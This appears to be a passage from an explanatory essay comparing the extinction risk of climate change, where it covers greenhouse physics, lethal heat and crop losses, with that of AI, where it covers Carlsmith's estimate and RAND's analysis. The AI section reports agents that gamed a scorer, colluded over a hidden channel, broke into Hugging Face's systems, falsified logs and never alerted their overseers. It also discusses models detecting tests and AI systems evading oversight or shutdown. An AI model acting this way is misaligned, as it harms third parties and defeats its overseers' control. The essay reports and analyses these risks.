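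Carlsmith's reviewers provide a rough check on the AI estimate. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, so errors of a hundredfold or more are clearly possible. Yet ten of the twelve gave a figure above 0.1 percent, Ord's estimate for climate change. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so they are not a fair sample of experts. Their answers still suggest that the ranking is more reliable than the probabilities behind it, provided that Ord's climate figure is not much too low.

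### Policies that do not depend on a ranking

Narayanan and Kapoor, who have since argued that AI is a normal technology, want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and forecasters to explain how they reached their numbers. Protecting hospitals and power grids against hackers would fit this advice, because criminals attack them whether or not an AI system ever does. Replacing coal plants would also fit, because cleaner air saves lives however strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

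The rule is not neutral, however, because it excludes measures that do more good than harm only if the risk is high, such as a halt to training the most powerful systems. Those are the measures people disagree about most. The reader who objected that uncertainty applies in both directions proposed a second condition, that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Even with both conditions, a government that can afford the hospital security or the coal replacement, but not both, still has to decide which comes first.

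## Could climate change cause human extinction?

Ord, Halstead and Thorstad disagree about how small the extinction risk from climate change is, but parts of the question depend much less on personal judgement. Physicists can calculate how much heat an atmosphere releases to space, and physiologists can measure how much heat a body can stand. To kill everyone directly, warming would have to make the whole planet too hot to live on, or leave nowhere with enough food to sustain a population.

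### Could the oceans boil away?

The most extreme scenario is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the warming stops only when the surface reaches about 1,100°C. Venus probably went through one. In 2009, the climate scientist James Hansen wrote that burning all the world's oil, gas and coal carried "a substantial chance" of starting one on Earth, and that burning the tar sands and tar shale as well made it "a dead certainty".

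Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, concluded that carbon dioxide almost certainly cannot trigger a runaway greenhouse. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and evaporates more water. This feedback amplifies warming on today's Earth, but the warming eventually stops because a hotter surface also sends more heat to space. In a runaway, the air is so thick with water vapour that heat escapes only from the upper atmosphere, where the temperature no longer depends on the temperature at the ground. The planet can then lose no more than about 300 watts per square metre, however hot its surface gets, and it keeps heating up if it absorbs more sunlight than that.

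Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Carbon dioxide warms the surface without increasing that amount, so it can't push the planet over the limit. Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, and could cross the limit if it reflected much less. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that this share would have to fall to 16 percent to reach even the lowest estimate of the limit, and Earth would then absorb an extra 45 watts per square metre. Removing every low cloud would supply about 25 of those watts and turning all land into ocean another 5, which would leave a third of the gap.

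They don't rule out a runaway greenhouse effect. Scientists have a poor understanding of how clouds and humidity behave in very hot, steamy air, and thick high clouds might spread and trap heat. Climate sensitivity would probably rise steeply before a runaway, which might give some warning.

Some of the alarm comes from loose use of the term "runaway greenhouse". *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide* lists meanings that range from self-reinforcing loss of ice sheets to Venus-like heat. Climate models also sometimes crash when researchers apply very strong warming, probably because some formula in the model no longer works at such temperatures. People have taken these crashes for a runaway greenhouse too.

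### A planet at 57°C

A moist greenhouse is less extreme than a runaway greenhouse and harder to rule out. The oceans stay liquid, but water vapour becomes a major part of the lower atmosphere, and the climate settles at a much higher temperature. Goldblatt and Watson say that theory does not exclude this. They cite a 1986 calculation that a moist greenhouse would require more than 10,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, probably more than people could produce by burning all conventional fossil fuels. The air now contains about 430 ppm.

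Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean. When they raised carbon dioxide from 354 to 770 ppm, the planet warmed by 4.6°C and then stabilized. At 1,520 ppm, the winds that carry heat out of the tropics weakened, and deep storm clouds spread over regions that had been clear, trapping more heat than they reflected. The average surface temperature rose above 57°C before the clouds became thick enough to stop the warming. Cutting carbon dioxide back to 770 ppm did not bring the old climate back.

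Humid air at 57°C would kill anyone without artificial cooling, so this warming could cause human extinction if it can happen on Earth. But the simulated planet had no land, seasons or sea ice, and it started about 6°C warmer than Earth. A different version of the same model, set up to represent Earth, stayed stable at 4,480 ppm and became unstable somewhere between that level and 8,960 ppm. Popp and colleagues say that Earth would need a stronger push than their simulated planet did.

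### Could the low clouds break up?

A third possibility needs less carbon dioxide than a moist greenhouse on Earth probably would. Sheets of low cloud called stratocumulus shade about a fifth of the tropical oceans. *Extreme CO2 levels could trigger clouds ‘tipping point’* (Hausfather, 2019) describes a 2019 simulation by Schneider and colleagues in which these clouds broke up when carbon dioxide passed 1,200 ppm.

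These clouds survive because their tops lose heat to the sky. The cooled air sinks, and the churning this causes brings up moisture from the sea. Extra carbon dioxide makes the air above the clouds send more heat back down, so the tops cool less and the churning weakens. Eventually the clouds lose their supply of moisture and scatter. Such clouds cover about 6.5 percent of the Earth's surface, and where they break up, the sea absorbs roughly 100 more watts per square metre. In the more sensitive climate models, each extra watt averaged over the planet brings about 1.2°C of warming, so the loss of the clouds adds

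0.065 × 100 × 1.2 ≈ 8°C.

Carbon dioxide at 1,200 ppm would already have warmed the planet by about 5°C, so the total warming would be 13°C. In the simulation, the clouds returned only when the concentration fell below 300 ppm, a level last seen about a century ago.

The simulation covered a small patch of ocean, and the researchers had to estimate how the wider atmosphere would respond. Air from high in the atmosphere sinks over these regions. This sinking should weaken as the planet warms, which would help the clouds survive. If it weakens quickly, the threshold rises to 2,200 ppm. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Hausfather to treat the result as "low confidence" until other groups reproduced it. *Exploring subtropical stratocumulus multiple equilibria using a mixed-layer model* (2022) partly supports the result. The clouds in its much simpler model also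 broke up abruptly, even without two feedbacks that Schneider's group had considered crucial.

*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) cites an estimate that burning all available fossil fuels would produce 2.75 doublings of atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2300. Starting from the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm, this gives 280 × 2^2.75, or about 1,880 ppm.

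| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 280 | The air before industrialisation |
| About 430 | Today |
| 550 | The result of stated policies, as Jehn and colleagues assumed in 2021 |
| About 1,100 | RCP 8.5, the highest standard emissions pathway, in 2100 |
| 1,200 to 2,200 | Low clouds break up in the 2019 simulation |
| 1,520 | Popp's ocean planet, which starts 6°C too warm, tips into a moist greenhouse |
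| About 1,880 | All available fossil fuels burned by 2300 |
| 4,480 to 8,960 | Another version of Popp's model becomes unstable |
| Over 10,000 | Moist greenhouse in the 1986 calculation |

Losing the low clouds is physically possible, but only if countries burn far more fossil fuel than they now plan to. A moist greenhouse would probably require more carbon than people could release, though published estimates of the threshold vary enough to leave some doubt.

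### Lethal humid heat

Thirteen degrees of warming might kill people through heat alone. Sherwood and Huber looked for the level of heat that nobody could survive, however fit or acclimatized. They used the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which shows how far evaporation can cool something. A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and must lose it through the skin, which stays at or below 35°C. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, sweating no longer removes heat, and after several hours even a healthy person in the shade overheats and dies.

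In the weather records they used, the wet-bulb temperature never exceeded 31°C anywhere. They estimated that it would start to pass 35°C in a few places with 7°C of global warming, and in the regions where most people now live with 11 to 12°C. In one of their simulations, equivalent to about 10°C of warming, peak summer wet-bulb temperatures in Siberia were higher than any in the tropics today.

Later work puts the danger at lower levels of warming. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that more complete climate models produce wet-bulb temperatures of 35°C around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at 3 to 4°C of warming, though not every year. Weather stations there have already recorded such temperatures for an hour or two at a time.

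The limit itself was also too high. Sherwood and Huber assumed a person who was naked, soaked, at rest and in a gale-force wind. When physiologists tested young, healthy volunteers doing very light activity in a heated chamber, the volunteers' body temperatures began to rise without levelling off at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C, and at lower values in hot, dry air. Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Greatly enhanced risk to humans*, combined this measured limit with climate projections and counted the hours that people would spend beyond it.

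| Global warming | Person-hours a year above 35°C wet-bulb | Person-hours a year above the measured limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 9 million | 44 billion |
| 2°C | 21 million | 86 billion |
| 3°C | 819 million | 350 billion |
| 4°C | 5.6 billion | 1,080 billion |

At 4°C of warming, about 2.7 billion people would face these conditions for the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days each year, and 364 million would face them for the equivalent of three months of such days. The port of Al Hudaydah in Yemen would have these conditions for 2,407 hours a year.

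These hours of exposure don't translate directly into deaths. Past the measured limit a person starts to overheat, and serious illness or death becomes more likely after about six hours, so shade, fans, cool rooms and rest at midday can save many lives. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a review of the physiology, treats the lower limit as a refinement of the 35°C one, since people wear clothes, move about and rarely stand in strong wind. Frail people die well below either limit. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the 2003 European heatwave killed people at wet-bulb temperatures under 28°C.

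Heat is therefore much deadlier than older estimates implied, but it is not a plausible cause of extinction at the warming UNEP projects. At 3°C, the worst conditions are concentrated in particular regions and seasons. Even at 10°C, Sherwood and Huber describe losing nearly half of the habitable land, and people could still live on the rest. Those on the lost land would have to move, risking conflict, or depend on air conditioning, which billions of them could not afford and which would make every power cut an emergency.

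### Could harvests fail everywhere?

Food supply could limit human survival long before heat does. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* summarises a 2025 study by Andrew Hultgren and colleagues of six staple crops in more than 12,000 regions. Earlier researchers usually assumed that farmers would adapt perfectly or not at all. Hultgren's group estimated how much farmers really adapt by comparing places with different climates and incomes. If two regions have the same heatwave and one loses less of its harvest, its farmers must be better prepared.

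Researchers found that each degree of warming reduces the world's capacity to produce food by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4 percent of what people now consume. With very high emissions, yields in 2100 would be 24 percent lower than they would be without further climate change. *Staple crops yields face 'substantial losses' in warming world* (Viglione, 2025) puts the loss at 11.2 percent with moderate emissions. Adaptation makes up for about a third of the damage with very high emissions and an eighth with moderate emissions. Rich grain regions such as the American Midwest lose the most, because farmers there have chosen varieties for high yields in a mild climate. Farmers who live on cassava in the poorest countries also lose heavily, and they have far fewer resources to cope with the loss.

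A loss of 11 or even 24 percent could cause famine if governments hoard grain, but it leaves most of the food supply in place. As a crude extension, suppose the loss stayed at 4.4 percent per degree however hot the world became. Then 12°C of warming would remove

12 × 4.4 ≈ 53 percent

of present consumption, leaving enough for nearly 4 billion people on today's diets. The real loss could be much worse, since crops can fail completely past a certain temperature. Jyoti Singh, a crop modeller at Columbia University, told Viglione that a method based on past harvests cannot cover the full range of possible futures. The calculation also ignores places that would gain. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* says that staple yields will fall mostly near the equator, while farming in temperate regions could benefit from warmer conditions. That is more hopeful for temperate farmers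 than Hultgren's result, and the disagreement matters, because any survivors of extreme warming would depend on cooler land.

A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would upset this pattern. The circulation carries warm water north, and without it northwestern Europe would become much colder and the tropical rain belts would shift. The IPCC had medium confidence in its sixth assessment that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100, but some researchers have since argued that this was too reassuring, and nobody knows the threshold for a collapse. The damage to harvests in Europe, West Africa and South Asia could be enormous, and Hultgren's estimates do not include it. But a collapse would redistribute heat and rain, so it would not ruin farming everywhere at once.

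### The estimate of six billion deaths

One simulation does come close to a general failure of the food supply. Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023), in *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality*, modelled a world that warms by 8 to 12°C or more by 2100. In the model, about 6 billion people starve, and the deaths are spread very unequally between countries. The paper uses the term "runaway global warming" for this scenario, which does not involve the oceans boiling.

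Critics object that the model holds cropland fixed. If heat ruined harvests in India or Brazil, real farmers would try to plough new fields in places like Canada or Siberia, but the model leaves this out. *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions*, which simulates farming in 235 river basins, finds that falling yields could change land use over large areas. So the objection is sound, and 6 billion is probably too high for the warming assumed.

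It is difficult to say how much too high the estimated toll is. Much of the far north has thin or waterlogged soil, and clearing land and building roads to it takes years. In this scenario the planet also warms by about 1°C or more every decade, so a region that suited wheat when the first farmers arrived might be too hot for it when their children took over. The estimate also omits factors that could raise the toll, such as war over the remaining land.

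The assumed warming is a bigger problem than the cropland. Richards and colleagues describe the scenario as artificial and built it by speeding up data from a very high emissions pathway. Their simulation estimates how bad extreme warming could be without estimating its probability. The assumed warming is far above UNEP's 2.8°C, and Halstead considered even 6°C very unlikely. If the scenario had a full 1 percent chance, it would add 60 million expected deaths (0.01 × 6 billion), fewer than Bressler's central estimate for 4.1°C of warming.

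It also does not model extinction. If 6 billion of the 8.2 billion people now alive died, about 2.2 billion would be left, roughly the world's population in the 1930s.

### What past hot climates show

Earth has been far hotter than any of the usual projections for 2100. In a 2024 reconstruction, Judd and colleagues estimated that the average surface temperature ranged from about 11°C to 36°C over the past 485 million years, compared with about 15°C today. Life persisted throughout, despite several mass extinctions.

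The best comparison for mammals is the early Eocene, around 50 million years ago. Sherwood and Huber estimate that the planet was then perhaps 10°C warmer than now but the tropics only 5 or 6°C warmer, so wet-bulb temperatures would usually have peaked each year at 32 or 33°C. Mammals could have tolerated that in most places, particularly if their body temperatures were slightly higher than ours. The larger mammals weighed on average about a tenth as much as those of later, cooler periods. This could be because smaller bodies shed heat more easily, but a change in food supply could also explain it.

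This is good evidence against a runaway. Carbon dioxide was probably just under 2,000 ppm, about the level people would produce by burning all fossil fuels, and the sun was only about half a percent fainter than it is now, yet Earth kept its oceans. But climate models need around 4,000 ppm to reproduce the ice-free Arctic of the Eocene, so they may be missing something that makes a hot planet hotter. One possibility is that low clouds break up, which is why the 2019 simulation interested even climate scientists who doubted its exact threshold.

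The Eocene is much weaker evidence about people who farm. Its animals could follow the plants they ate across continents without borders, whereas eight billion people depend on a few kinds of grain grown in fixed places. Every one of those crops was domesticated during the past 12,000 years or so, when the climate was fairly steady. Because mammals lived through the Eocene, we know that a hot Earth can support something like a human body, perhaps in small groups, but we can't infer from their survival whether it can support a city.

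Current warming is also faster than the warming about 55 million years ago, when the planet warmed by 5 to 8°C over thousands of years. Hausfather links that earlier warming to widespread extinctions on land and in the oceans. People have caused about 1.5°C of warming in less than two centuries and could nearly double it by 2100. Few species in the Eocene had to adapt so fast, so their survival is only partly reassuring about ours, or about the insects and soils that farming needs.

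### Why Ord lowered the climate risk

Every direct route to extinction described so far requires warming well above what UNEP expects, so the risk depends heavily on the chance of extreme warming. Ord thinks this chance has fallen, because people will probably emit less carbon than he once feared and the likely range for climate sensitivity has narrowed.

The formula for eventual warming, S × log₂(C / 280), shows how much each change matters. The table applies it to 550 ppm and to the 1,100 ppm of RCP 8.5.

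| Climate sensitivity (S) | Eventual warming at 550 ppm | Eventual warming at 1,100 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C (bottom of the new likely range) | 2.4°C | 4.9°C |
| 4°C (top of the new likely range) | 3.9°C | 7.9°C |
| 4.5°C (top of the old likely range) | 4.4°C | 8.9°C |
| 5°C (95 percent chance of a lower value) | 4.9°C | 9.9°C |

With RCP 8.5 and a sensitivity at the top of the old range, warming would eventually far exceed Sherwood and Huber's 7°C. Carbon dioxide would also be close to the concentration at which low clouds might break up. At 550 ppm, sensitivity would have to be about 7.2°C for warming to reach 7°C, and the IPCC is 95 percent certain that sensitivity is far lower than that. Lower emissions therefore do more than the narrower sensitivity range to rule out the worst outcomes. The formula covers only carbon dioxide, and other greenhouse gases would add to the warming.

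The narrower range also raises the lower bound from 1.5°C to 2.5°C, so the mild outcomes that some people hoped for have become about as implausible as the terrible ones. The narrowing is mostly good news about extinction risk, though it may be bad news about expected deaths.

Researchers still dispute the range. Hansen has argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, partly because he thinks air pollution has hidden more warming than the IPCC assumes. The lowest values are hard to reconcile with satellite measurements, which show the Earth gaining heat faster than it does in low-sensitivity models. The highest values would have made the last ice age colder than it seems to have been. If Hansen is right, present policies lead to a considerably more dangerous world, but the eventual warming at 550 ppm would still be about 4.4°C.

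In its sixth assessment, the IPCC found that many risks are higher at a given level of warming than it had judged in its fifth. For humid heat, the best estimate in 2010 was that some places would become physiologically unbearable at 7°C of warming, but by 2023 Vecellio's group was finding a sharp rise in dangerous exposure at 3°C. A world that warms by 2.8°C now looks considerably more deadly than it did when Ord was writing the book.

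These changes affect different parts of the risk, so they don't cancel out. Worse damage at 3°C adds many deaths in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, while a smaller chance of 8°C makes scenarios in which nowhere is safe less likely. Ord has good reason to say that the direct risk of extinction has fallen. The case is weaker for existential risk in his broader sense, because a permanent collapse might begin at temperatures where the expected damage has grown.

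### Would the survivors recover?

No known mechanism would directly kill everyone at 3, 4 or 5°C of warming, and physics and physiology strongly support this claim. People who rank climate change low sometimes also assume that the survivors would rebuild whatever happened, but that assumption has much less support.

There are some reasons to think climate change would not cause human extinction. Hundreds of millions of people live in cool countries. Even a disaster that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave 82 million people, many more than were alive when farming began. The survivors would have books, seeds and scrap metal, and they would know that electricity and vaccines are possible, which the first inventors did not.

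Past societies that recovered from collapse had neighbours to trade with and a climate that soon returned to something familiar. Survivors of a climate catastrophe might have neither. Much of the extra carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so they would have to farm in the conditions that caused the collapse. If the low clouds had gone, the heat would last until carbon dioxide fell to perhaps 300 ppm. Warming of 12°C is possible only if people burn most of the coal, oil and gas they can reach, so the survivors would also have to industrialise again without the cheap coal that powered the first industrialisation. Solar panels and dams might replace it if the survivors could still build them.

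No worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so nobody knows how likely one is to recover. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the indirect risk requires great confidence either that such a collapse won't happen or that people would recover from it. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 allows for more uncertainty, although it covers only the catastrophes that warming causes directly.

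## What evidence there is that AI could cause extinction

Physics limits how far carbon dioxide can heat the Earth, and researchers have used those limits to rule out some routes from warming to extinction. Nobody has found comparable limits on what a future AI system could do. The evidence on AI comes from tests of present models, a few serious incidents, and arguments about systems that do not exist yet, and each kind covers only some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

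### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the six steps to catastrophe by 2070 that Thorstad and others reviewed. The steps concern AI systems that can make and carry out plans, outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or political strategy, and understand fairly accurately what they could do with more power.

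Because each of Carlsmith's figures assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying them gives the chance of all six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far | Main evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems | 65% | 65% | Measured abilities |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | What companies are doing |
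| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | Tests and incidents |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Much smaller incidents, otherwise judgement |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% | Theory and judgement |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A judgement of value |

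In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent but left the report's six probabilities unchanged. Both totals are uncertain. Low and high values for the six probabilities gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and Carlsmith admitted that the central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on mood.

The total is also not an estimate of extinction, because people could lose power permanently and still survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the two outcomes separately, and the claim that losing control would lead to extinction needs its own evidence.

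### How a chain of estimates can mislead

Some people distrust any figure reached by multiplying guesses, and Carlsmith shared part of that worry. Multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a total that is too low, because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If someone should be 99 percent sure of each of six steps but gives each only 90 percent, the total comes out as 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, instead of 0.99⁶, or 94 percent.

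It is also hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth step, AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and people have failed to prevent it. Someone who pictures today's world instead will overestimate the chance that people would regain control. The chain also leaves out routes that skip a step, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of curiosity despite weak incentives. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

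Short chains have the opposite fault, because they can hide how many separate things must go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, again about 5 percent. That agreement is weak support, since Carlsmith chose the second set of figures after getting used to the first. Carlsmith gave two further reasons to suspect that the estimate was too high. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people Carlsmith discussed the subject with were already worried.

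It is unknown how far these errors cancel out. The chain is useful because a reader can replace the figure for any step when new evidence on that step arrives, and a good deal has arrived since 2021.

### What present systems can do, and why companies build them

The evidence is best for the first step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions by February. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could reliably finish some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The half-hour figure soon went out of date, because by July OpenAI's agents were keeping up a joint hacking project for days.

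Carlsmith's 65 percent estimate covered the whole period to 2070, so it now looks cautious. The main reservation is that researchers can measure ability most easily on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as Olympiad problems and programming, and machines can't mark political strategy in the same way. Bengio and colleagues also called abilities "jagged", because systems that did well on expert questions still had trouble recovering from simple errors in long tasks.

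The evidence for the second step is how companies spend their money and train their models. Carlsmith's main doubt was that systems that plan and understand their situation might not be very useful, and companies would use simpler tools instead. Companies are now building agents as fast as they can, and OpenAI trained some of its models to be highly persistent. That removes most of the doubt about planning, though a company might still prefer systems with little understanding of the wider world.

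Being certain of both steps would only raise Carlsmith's total from about 5 percent to about 10 percent. The rest of the disagreement is about whether people can control the AI systems they build.

### Signs of unintended behaviour

Carlsmith gave the third step a probability of only 40 percent, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many faults before a company releases a system, unless the system deceives the testers. Testing has since become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

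*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matched evidence to Carlsmith's steps, listed a similar awareness among the preconditions for catastrophe. Some systems would know that they were AI systems, and whether they were in training or in use. Researchers have now observed at least part of this. A model may recognise a test simply because tests resemble one another, and may behave just as well outside it. But good behaviour in a test is less reassuring when the model may have known it was being tested.

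### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious recorded incident of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. They found a channel for exchanging messages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, to find out how the scorer worked.

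Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Roughly 1,200 of them used the channel, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest.

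The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, and took no payment from OpenAI. They had six days on its premises and access to over a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. This makes the evidence on the agents' behaviour better than for most incidents, though it covers only about a week.

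Three findings matter most for Carlsmith's chain. First, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in their reasoning about the attack suggests a plan to gain power over people. Second, they often wrote that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. Third, at least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not a human reader.

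Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent's training had given it enough restraint to decide against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but not enough to stop using the access it had gained.

### A warning, or a badly run test?

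Many researchers regard the attack as a warning that people could lose control of more capable systems. On this reading, the attack matters because several parts of the AI scenario occurred together: the agents had an aim nobody intended, gained access in order to achieve it, hid some of what they did, and cooperated. In early September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

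Hattiangadi and colleagues think this description is misleading. They call the episode reward hacking, which means doing a task in a way its designers did not intend. Much simpler machines do this, including the Roomba robot vacuum. In their view, the models have no intentions and cannot disobey anyone. OpenAI trained them to persist, removed many safeguards, gave them impossible tasks and left them running for weeks with too little supervision, so they predictably persisted. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* also describes the agents' joint effort as reward hacking.

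The label "reward hacking" is right, but it is less reassuring than Hattiangadi's group suggests. Carlsmith's fourth step is about systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives, and reward hacking is one such problem. How much harm it does depends on the system's abilities, and a vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal cannot recruit hundreds of others or break into a company.

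The scenario also doesn't require intentions in the human sense. Whether the models had any matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame, but much less for deciding whether anyone could stop them. Hattiangadi's group makes a strong case for blaming OpenAI. Gowers's main argument in January 2025 was that AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. He found that specialists had already answered this and other old arguments.

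Hattiangadi's group is more persuasive about the conditions of the test. OpenAI had asked for hacking and removed protections found in its ordinary products, so the attack is a poor guide to how often a released model would do this. The agents' aim was also narrow. Their activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many of the runs ended and the break-in had produced little that helped to fool the scorer, whereas agents that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue.

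The attack fits Thorstad's point that misaligned goals can be minor, but it also shows that a minor goal, passing an exam, was enough to cause a large and organised break-in. Hattiangadi and colleagues can fairly say that the attack does not make an AI apocalypse likely, but it does not support their view that the probability is minuscule.

### What the official assessments conclude

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its writers have full discretion over the text, whereas government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. It makes no policy recommendations. Both sceptics and pessimists contributed to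 the 2026 edition. Sayash Kapoor was one of its writers, and Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were among its senior advisers.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of early 2026 could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what they thought such systems would have to do much better: plan on their own over long periods, hide their actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist attempts to shut them down. Five months after that assessment, OpenAI's agents did the first four to a limited extent. But they did so against an automatic scorer, with few people watching, which is much easier than defeating a government trying to switch the system off.

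Experts' views on the likelihood of a loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog that summarised the assessment. Bengio and colleagues say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may mean the harm comes first.

In 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that AI was outpacing scientific understanding and government policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Several members then criticised the tone of the debate in September, after Jacob Coxon said that people in the industry thought AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind,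 as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, complained that people talk as if the danger were either killer robots or nothing much.

Critics of Ord's ranking could easily read too much into these remarks. Barral and Ressa were objecting to how people talk about the danger, not to estimates of its size. Barral also works for a company that builds AI, which is a reason for caution if Jaan Tallinn's wealth is. At the same event Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, drew the most useful distinction, between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate from it. That boundary now falls within the fourth step of Carlsmith's chain. Researchers have seen models pursue unintended aims by unauthorised means, but they have not seen this cause anything close to a trillion dollars of damage. Damage on that scale,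 and every later step in the chain, is extrapolation.

### Could an AI system kill everyone?

RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied whether extinction could follow if people lost control of AI, in a 2025 report called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

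Their test cases were nuclear war, disease and climate change:

| Means | RAND's finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not enough to cause extinction, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered diseases | A plausible threat, if AI also reached the communities that isolated themselves |
| Ordinary climate change, accelerated by AI | Not enough, because people could move as far as the poles |
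| Greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide | Enough, if AI had several hundred million tonnes made without anyone stopping it |

The difficulty in each case is the last few survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000,

and RAND's team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, the death rate would have to be about 99.99994 percent. Survivors would be scattered and hiding, so an AI system would have to go on hunting them after the society that supplied its electricity and spare parts had collapsed.

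Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that could do it, the ability to get people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. But the team did not confirm its hypothesis. Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps by accident, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI might kill everyone one day.

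RAND's analysis is careful within its scope and applies the same standard to both hazards. By that standard, carbon dioxide alone does not threaten extinction, which agrees with the evidence from physics and physiology. AI might, but only with abilities that no present system has. RAND did not estimate probabilities, so its findings support Ord's ranking of AI above climate change as an extinction risk, but not the size of the gap between them.

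The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had overstated how hard it would be to cause extinction. An AI system with permanent control could take as long as it needed and would not need advanced weapons. Past genocides show that a power in full control of a population can destroy it with simple means. This is a good answer to the problem of scattered survivors, who can hide from a plague for a year but perhaps could not hide from a hostile government for a thousand years. However, the reply assumes permanent control, which is Carlsmith's fifth step and the one with the least evidence. It also does not explain why a system with nothing left to fear from people would kill them.

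### Five kinds of extinction scenario

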